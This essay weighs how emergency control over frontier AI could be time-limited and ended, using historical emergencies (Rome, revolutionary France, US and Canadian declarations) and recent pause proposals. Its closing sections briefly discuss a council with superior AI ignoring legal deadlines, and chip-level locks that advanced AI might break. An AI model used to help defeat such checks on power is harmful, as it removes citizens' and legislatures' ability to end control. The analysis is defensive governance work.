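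In *Moral spillovers*, Mullen and Nadler (2008) studied how people react to a verdict that offends them, using data from 115 students who read about a doctor on trial for an illegal late abortion. Among those with strong moral convictions in favour of abortion rights, willingness to accept the verdict, on a scale from −3 to 3, averaged 2.07 after an acquittal and −0.58 after a conviction. Whether the trial was fair made no significant difference. After a conviction, these students were also more likely to keep a borrowed pen, which the researchers had secretly numbered in invisible ink.

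Elizabeth Mullen and Linda Skitka tested three explanations for such findings in *Exploring the psychological underpinnings of the moral mandate effect* (2006). The first was that people with strong convictions search harder for flaws in a procedure when they dislike its outcome, and the second was that they favour the side that shares their views. The two studies supported the third explanation, that a morally offensive outcome makes people angry and the anger affects how they judge everything else. If that is right, a council might be most likely to reject a lawful vote in the days after losing it.

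Napier and Tyler (2008), in *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?*, challenged the claim that moral conviction overrides concern for procedure. Skitka and Mullen (2008) defended it in their reply, *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns*, pointing out that people's views of a procedure before a decision did little to predict whether they accepted the decision. They conceded that these earlier views sometimes predicted how fair people thought the procedure was afterwards. The timing matters because people who hate a result may decide only then that the procedure was unfair.

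None of this research shows how rulers behave. The students judged other people's conduct and had no power to lose, and taking a pen is very different from deceiving a parliament. The experiments may be better evidence of how the public would react. If citizens are sure that AI could kill everyone, many of them might forgive a council that hid a study, and the council would know this.

### The One Ring

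Critics of centralised AI have compared a project that reaches AGI far ahead of everyone else to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. The Ring gives its owner enormous power, and wise characters refuse it because they fear what they would do with it, even with good intentions. The writer who developed this comparison deliberately gave only the case against centralisation, but acknowledged that a single project might be unavoidable or even the best option, for example if rival projects could not agree on high safety standards.

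Controlling the most powerful AI could corrupt people as Tolkien's Ring does, even though AI, unlike the Ring, isn't evil in itself. Most people behave well partly because they need other people, who can refuse to work with them, criticise them or vote them out. Someone with that control may no longer need anybody, so these pressures weaken. They might then do something atrocious and justify it as the safer choice. An organisation with that much power would also attract people who want power for its own sake.

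The argument also includes a moral objection that applies even if no one behaves badly. If one group can do whatever it likes to everyone else, then everyone else lives at its mercy, however kind it is, just as a slave with a gentle master is still a slave. A defender of the council could correctly reply that people are also at the mercy of a reckless AI company, but that is more a reason to control the company than to free the council from control.

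The essay's practical advice, which is close to Walzer's, is to trust people more with a decision to centralise AI if they openly recognise that there is something wrong about it. This would help exclude the most self-satisfied candidates. But ambitious people can learn to sound troubled, and someone who held power without rivals would face no consequences if their regret proved false.

### When commitment makes people let go

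Devotion to a cause can also make people give up power. In March 1783, near the end of the American War of Independence, unpaid officers at Newburgh, New York, considered defying Congress. George Washington, their commander, could have led them, but he talked them out of it. He returned his commission to Congress that December, a month after the British left New York City.

Washington was at least as committed to his cause as Krogh was, but Washington's cause was self-government, which he could not have served by seizing power from Congress. If a council's only aim is to prevent a catastrophe, nothing in that aim requires it ever to give up power. If it also counts a tyranny that nobody can remove as a catastrophe, as the usual definition of existential catastrophe does, then obeying the limits on its power is part of preventing catastrophe.

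Washington also had an obvious moment to leave, since everybody could see that the British had gone, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat had to rely on less public evidence. He joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build one, and he left. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason but stayed. He later recalled that some wanted to see whether the bomb would work and others said it would save American lives in the war against Japan.

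Rotblat gave up a job, which is much easier than giving up control of a country or an industry, and his colleagues' new reasons for staying were not necessarily bad. But he had a specific fear that evidence could remove, and he quit when it did. A council member who says only that she wants to keep humanity safe has not named any condition under which she would give up control.

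## How emergencies have ended, and rules for ending one over AI

The early Romans limited emergency rule in advance rather than letting the person in charge decide when the emergency was over. When a war or revolt seemed too much for the two consuls who normally ran the republic, the Senate could ask them to name a *dictator*. He could command almost everybody, but he had to resign when his task was done, or after six months at the latest. Livy tells of Cincinnatus, who left his farm in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army and resigned as dictator on the sixteenth day. Historians doubt the details, but dictators seem to have largely respected the limit for about three centuries.

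The office then fell out of use until 82 BC, when the general Lucius Sulla captured Rome. A new law made him dictator for as long as he needed to write laws and put the republic in order. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, rebuilt the constitution and then resigned. Julius Caesar took the dictatorship for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC, a few weeks before senators stabbed him to death.

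Sulla and Caesar got past the six-month limit because each had an army loyal to him personally, and the assemblies that voted them longer terms were in no position to refuse. The limit had worked while the dictator was an ordinary member of the ruling class who would soon have to live among his equals again. An AI council could start out under the same constraint, as Cincinnatus did, but become as hard to refuse as Sulla if the systems it controlled became powerful enough.

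### "Until the peace"

In October 1793 France's revolutionary parliament, the Convention, declared that the government would be "revolutionary until the peace". France was at war with most of its neighbours and faced revolts at home. The Convention had recently written a democratic constitution, which voters had approved, but it delayed the constitution until the end of the war, and the constitution never took effect.

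The Committee of Public Safety held much of the real power, but it needed a new mandate from the Convention every month. This limit was much stricter on paper than the Roman one, but the Convention kept renewing the mandate, and the same men served from September 1793 until the following July, except for one who was guillotined. By the early summer of 1794 French armies were winning. Yet a new law in June made trials faster, and the Paris tribunal sent more than 1,300 people to their deaths in the next seven weeks. The Committee lost its dominance only when frightened colleagues had Robespierre, its best-known member, arrested and executed. France did not make peace with Britain until 1802, and the two countries were at war again 14 months later.

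Whoever wrote "until the peace" may well have meant it, but a government that has to leave when peace comes also has a lot of influence over whether that happens. The pause in Sanders's bill would last until a new agency is ready, so it has a milder version of the same weakness.

### An emergency that outlived its hostages

In 1973 a US Senate committee found that the country had been in a declared state of emergency for forty years, because presidents had left old declarations in force. Congress tried to fix this with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers that rested on those declarations and made every new emergency lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. The Act also required both chambers to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency.

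President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, ten days after militants took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties kept renewing the emergency every year for more than four decades. The yearly notices give two reasons, both true but largely unrelated to the hostages: relations with Iran have not returned to normal, and work on the 1981 agreements continues.

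By 2025 more than forty national emergencies were in force. Most impose sanctions on foreigners and hardly affect daily life in America, so the number is less alarming than it sounds. But it does show how easily an emergency can outlast its expiry date. The president, who uses the powers, can renew them with one notice and without any vote.

Congress could originally end an emergency by itself. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against that kind of arrangement in another case, and since 1985 Congress has needed a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, the House fell 38 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override him, and the emergency continued.

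### One that ended early, and one that became ordinary law

Canada declared an emergency on 14 February 2022, when lorry drivers protesting against pandemic rules had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The declaration would have expired after 30 days, but the government revoked it after nine, two days after the House of Commons had approved it by 185 votes to 151. Canada's Emergencies Act requires a public inquiry after every emergency. The inquiry's commissioner found that the government had met the legal threshold for declaring one, but in 2024 a federal judge found that it hadn't.

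Three things made this emergency easier to end than one run by an AI council would be. Anyone in Ottawa could see that the lorries had gone. The police and courts had kept working throughout, so no ministry had to learn new duties before the emergency could end. The government was also about to face a vote in the Senate.

France's state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 is a less reassuring case, because it officially ended but versions of several of its powers became permanent. Parliament extended the emergency six times before it expired on schedule in November 2017. By then, a new statute had put versions of those powers, such as restricting where a suspect may go, into ordinary law until the end of 2020. Parliament postponed that expiry date and then, in 2021, made the powers permanent.

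### What happens to democracies in the meantime

A few famous cases can't show how often emergencies do lasting damage. *Autocratization by Decree* (Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, 2021) looked at 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. This is a relative increase. If four in every hundred democracies would erode in an ordinary year, seven in a hundred would erode during an emergency, and the other 93 would not.

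The harder problem is telling whether emergencies cause democratic erosion. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency because it helps him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one democracy in ten has such a leader. Those democracies have a 20% chance of eroding in any year, the others have a 2% chance, and emergencies don't change either figure. If the leaders who plan to weaken the courts declare emergencies in a quarter of their years and the rest in a tenth, democracies will erode in 5.9% of emergency years and 3.5% of other years. That is a difference of about 68%, close to what Lührmann and Rooney found, even though emergencies do no harm in this example. Wars and economic collapse could also cause both the emergency and the erosion.

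The study gives parliaments a reason to write strict rules for emergency powers, because they can't tell in advance which kind of leader will use those powers. It doesn't prove that a well-meaning council would damage democracy by holding them.

### Who declares, who rules and how many must agree

In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino pointed out that in Rome the Senate decided whether there was an emergency and somebody else exercised the powers. This separation matters as much as the six-month limit, because a person who wanted to be dictator could not simply announce that the state needed one. The United States has no such separation, since the president declares the emergency, uses the powers and renews them.

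A parliament might let an independent panel decide whether the danger from AI still justified emergency control, and leave the council to decide which models companies could train. The council would then have to convince people who gained nothing from keeping it in power. Even a legally independent panel would depend on the council if it learned about dangerous models only from the council's reports, so it would need its own staff inside the laboratories.

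Ferejohn and Pasquino also observed that stable democracies now rarely use the emergency clauses in their constitutions and instead pass ordinary statutes that grant special powers. This keeps the legislature involved, but a statute can easily outlast the crisis, as in France.

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed requiring larger majorities to renew an emergency the longer it lasts. Under his plan in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the executive could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for about two months. Renewing it for another two months would take 60% of the votes, the two months after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. South Africa's constitution is less strict, requiring a majority of the National Assembly for the first extension and 60% for each later one.

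Applied to the invented council's two-year terms, in a parliament of 100 members who all vote, Ackerman's percentages would work like this:

| Vote | Votes needed to keep the council | Votes that end its control |
|---|---|---|
| First renewal | 51 | 50 |
| Second renewal | 60 | 41 |
| Third renewal | 70 | 31 |
| Fourth and later renewals | 80 | 21 |

Suppose 75 of the 100 members support the council at every vote. Under simple majority rule, it would keep control indefinitely. Under Ackerman's rule, it would win three renewals and lose the fourth, so its control would end after eight years even though the 25 opponents had persuaded no one. Under a rule like the American one, which lets the holder of emergency powers veto a vote to end them, ending control would take 67 votes, so the council could keep it with only 34 supporters.

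The rising majorities don't guarantee that the emergency will end. A council with 85 loyal supporters would win every vote. They also give great power to a minority, which might be wrong or might be doing a favour for the three companies that want to train larger models. Twenty-one members could demand almost anything in return for their votes.

The rule may suit AI less well than the terrorist attacks Ackerman was writing about, after which fear is usually greatest at the start and then fades. The danger from AI could grow as models improve, so the rule might require the widest agreement just when control mattered most. Parliament could let a new danger, backed by new evidence, restart the sequence at 51 votes. But then the council would have a strong reason to find new dangers. Some presidents have restarted their term limits in a similar way, by adopting a new constitution and claiming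 that their earlier terms no longer counted.

### What AI proposals say about stopping

The clearest rules for ending emergency powers over AI come from the Cato Institute's October 2026 essay on American state governors. Under its proposal, a governor could declare an AI emergency only on objective findings that others could verify, for instance from a technical body independent of the company whose system caused the incident. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days. Once ratified, it would expire after a fixed term, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The legislature would also list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as seizing property.

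The Cato essay's examples come from the pandemic. A 1945 Michigan law let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, while a newer one required the legislature's consent after 28 days. When the legislature refused in 2020, the governor relied on the 1945 law, which the state's Supreme Court then struck down. A time limit in one law does little if another law grants similar powers without a limit. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution to cap emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. They also removed the governor's power to veto a resolution ending an emergency, which he had used the year before. According to the essay, such reforms were needlessly partisan because they came only after governors had used the powers.

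A research note from Forethought proposes a much shorter measure, a one-month pause in frontier development. The United States would promise in advance to begin the pause when an intelligence explosion seemed about to start, and would use the month to hold a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and anything else the explosion might disrupt. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. One month is a clear limit, but the convention could be extended if more time was needed, and the note doesn't say who would decide this or how many extensions there could be.

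Other proposals pair a short delay with a rule that has no obvious end. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and called for a law based on five principles. One is a waiting period before companies may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. It would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026), and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

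Each wait would end by itself, but the rule would apply again to the next model. If the agency extended the wait from 90 days to nine years, the delay would become close to a ban. News reports of the plan mention the power to lengthen the wait, but no upper limit and no vote the agency would have to win first. The plan might not count as emergency control, since it would be an ordinary law with appeals, but it would come much closer if the agency could extend the wait as it liked.

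Some plans would last until a condition is met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt "for as long as is necessary" to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, think that could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, or individual calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need its approval and be monitored. Inspectors would watch any site with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

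*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, has a target year but no binding deadline. In the version summarised in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives around 2040. If researchers still can't make it safe, the pause may continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give the plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

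OpenAI also prefers a condition to a date for loosening limits on AI. Altman said that limits on how far AI may surpass people could loosen as confidence in safety measures grows and people become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That at least describes movement in the right direction, but it leaves open whose confidence counts.

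### Who would judge whether the danger remains

The argument for extending an emergency begins with the claim that a catastrophe is still possible, and a good rule would let someone other than the holder of the emergency powers decide whether that is true. The independent technical body in Cato's essay is a good start, but the essay calls for it to be independent of the company, which is the interested party when an emergency begins. At a renewal the interested party is the governor, and the essay doesn't require the body to be independent of him. The legislature's vote partly makes up for this.

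Forethought's panel of leading experts would decide when the emergency starts, using benchmarks as a guide, but would have no stated role in deciding when it stops. A commenter on the note pointed out that the experts might also declare an intelligence explosion that never comes. With a one-month limit, that mistake would do little harm unless the delegates kept waiting for the explosion.

A single national AGI project would be the hardest holder of emergency powers to judge from outside, so much depends on the people inside it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes ways to make such a project safer without taking a position on whether it is a good idea. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe and another would manage it, so that nobody assessed their own work. Technical staff who thought the project unsafe could formally dissent through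 a representative, who would keep their names secret, and somebody would have to resolve the dissent. This channel is meant for people who fear that the project is too reckless, but it could easily also serve people who think the danger has passed, and their view would matter just as much when the powers came up for renewal.

Plan A does best on this test, because laboratories would have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres. Foreign governments and universities could then check the evidence themselves, which nobody could do with the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Other people would also learn from the published material how to build advanced AI, which Kokotajlo accepts because he wants other companies and countries to catch up.

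Under Amodei's plan, an agency would set the capability thresholds at which it could block a model. It would therefore judge the danger that justified its own powers, though evaluators with access similar to an employee's would supply some of the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports much of the plan, asked in thezvi who would audit the companies' risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. OpenAI's plan is even vaguer. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify that laboratories respected it or what would happen if one didn't.

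### Who would take over, and who would count the cost

Under Cato's reforms, the ordinary government takes over again when an emergency ends. If the legislature doesn't vote, the governor's special powers lapse and the usual laws apply again. This works well after a flood, but after ten years of emergency control over AI, staff at the usual agencies might no longer know how to do the work. The essay has no provision for keeping them in practice. Its short deadlines would make such a long emergency less likely but don't rule it out.

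An advantage of the Forethought convention is that it would design what comes next while the pause was still in force. Because this would be the only reason for the pause, the holder could not say after two years that nobody had prepared a successor. According to the note, though, the United States would probably still be "calling the shots", so the strongest party would also have the most influence over who replaced it.

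Plan A would create several possible successors at once because it has no single global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, so officials in many countries would learn the job, and people could compare how well they did it. If one country's regulator prevented accidents while allowing twice as much research, the stricter regulators would have to explain why they allowed less. People couldn't make that comparison if a single council had authority over all frontier AI.

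Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to plan from the beginning for what happens after they build AGI, and to keep open the option of giving up on building it quickly if that can't be done safely. A project could keep that option for decades without keeping open the option of giving its authority to somebody else.

Harm from waiting gets less attention in these plans than harm from AI. Scher and colleagues are unusually frank about it, listing the useful AI that people would have to do without, the cost to industry and financial markets, the secrets that might leak through inspections, and "some pathways for authoritarian risk", which they consider smaller than the risk of continuing as now. This is an honest estimate at the start, but if a halt lasted thirty years, somebody would need to repeat it regularly, preferably somebody who did not run the halt. Cato asks for fresh evidence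 at each renewal but doesn't say that it should cover the harm done by the powers themselves.

Kokotajlo expects the cost of Plan A to be modest, because even a slowed-down AI industry could make the economy roughly double every year. That forecast may be far too high. If so, people would give up less growth during the pause than he imagines, but they would also have less wealth to make the wait comfortable.

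A wait can also do too little, which gives people a reason to extend it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests Amodei's proposal in a forecasting model made by Kokotajlo's organisation. In the forecast, a 60-day wait for each new AI model delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily, delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

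Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. At the rate of the 60-day result, gaining even one year would require a wait of almost six months per model. The wait would probably have to be longer still, since the 60-day wait produced less delay per day than the 14-day one. These figures depend on one model of a very uncertain process. If they are roughly right, though, the plan's own aim would put the agency under pressure to lengthen the wait almost as soon as it began.

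### Whether the holder could block the end

An emergency that ends unless people renew it is harder to prolong than one that continues until people stop it. Cato's reforms take the first approach and leave renewal to the legislature, so a governor who wanted to stay in control would have to win votes. But the essay doesn't limit the number of renewals or require larger majorities for later ones, so a governor with a friendly legislature could keep renewing the emergency for years.

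An executive council would govern the international halt, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the halt so that it can adapt quickly. If ending it required both countries to agree, either could prolong it alone, but if either could leave at will, it might collapse in their first serious quarrel. An agreement could reduce both risks by giving each country the right to leave after a long notice period, during which inspections would continue.

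People who worry about tyranny often object to the halt for this reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the proposal's starting point, reply in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. They say one more ban would be "a drop in the bucket" for state power. Their treaty would also forbid governments to build superintelligence, so the officials enforcing it would not have one to use against everyone else.

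That last point is a good one, and it distinguishes the halt from a single national project. An inspectorate without advanced AI is in roughly the same position as a nuclear inspectorate, which parliaments know how to close. The comparison with chemical weapons is weaker, because those treaties don't require anyone to stop computers from improving. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if chips and algorithms keep advancing, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop in ten years, and they answer that humanity need not allow those advances. So the ban can stay unintrusive only if it also covers research on chips and algorithms, and somebody has to enforce that for as long as the ban lasts. Their reply gives no end date for the ban and no procedure for ending it.

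Plan A tries to make the arrangement reversible with hardware. If the deal broke down, any computing power built since it began would be destroyed, so that neither side could use it to race ahead. Each country might hold a kill switch over its rival's new data centres, or the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could destroy the buildings without bloodshed. This would make it much harder for one side to turn the pause into permanent dominance. But it is designed for governments that distrust each other, and would do less for citizens whose own government and its rival both wanted the pause to continue.

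The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have authority from Congress to approve or refuse key decisions, such as training a new model or giving a model more freedom to act. This is a real check as long as the project's leaders obey the board. The plan also calls for a detailed response to an internal power grab, which suggests that the leaders might not obey it.

### What a deadline can and can't do

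A fixed expiry date may end control during a crisis. Suppose a crisis serious enough to need the council happens once a year, at a random time, and lasts a month. Any given expiry date then has a one-in-twelve chance of falling during a crisis, and over five renewals the chance that at least one does is 35%. Each time, the council could honestly say that it would be mad to leave now. A hostile company or foreign government could also wait for the date and start a dangerous training run the next morning.

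A rule should provide for this in advance. Parliament might allow one short extension, perhaps of 60 days, to finish dealing with a crisis that had already begun, and forbid a second one for the same crisis. The council could also hand over responsibility for new decisions on the due date and keep only its emergency team in place until the crisis ended. Neither would help much if the crisis lasted for years, but then the council would be asking for a new term and should have to win it in the usual way.

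Renewal may also become a habit. The Convention voted every month and Carter's successors signed every year, so requiring more frequent renewals doesn't solve the problem. It may even make it worse, because a monthly vote attracts less attention than one held every two years. Members of parliament who fear blame for the next accident have little reason to oppose a renewal. One remedy is to make the powers shrink unless parliament votes to keep each of them. At the second renewal, for instance, the council might automatically lose its authority over medium-sized models. Anyone who wanted it to keep that authority would have to explain why the ministry still couldn't oversee those models, which is the easier part of the job.

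The most serious objection is that a holder with much more capable AI than anyone else could ignore all of these rules. Forethought raises this objection to its own convention, since the United States might have all the power soon afterwards anyway. It replies that the United States might keep its word voluntarily, and that the convention could build in ways to enforce its treaties, such as by requiring further development to go through an international collaboration. The first reply is only a hope, but the second would work if the other countries got real control over the collaboration's computers before the month was over.

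A fixed end date can help people resist even a strong holder of emergency powers, because it lets them refuse orders together. If the council's authority ends at midnight on 31 December, every engineer, judge and chip supplier knows that an order given on 1 January is unlawful, and knows that the others know it too. If the authority lasts "until the danger passes", each of them has to decide separately whether it has passed, and most would probably wait for somebody else to refuse first.

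That helps only while the council still needs engineers and suppliers. If it stops needing them, the deadline might have to be built into its AI chips. Scher and colleagues want AI chips to have tamper-resistant mechanisms that let inspectors see how owners use the chips. Engineers might be able to adapt such a mechanism so that the council's chips stopped working every two years unless parliament supplied a new key. Nobody has shown that this lock would hold against a determined owner with advanced AI. Parliament would also have to insist on it at the beginning, before the council had any AI that could break it.
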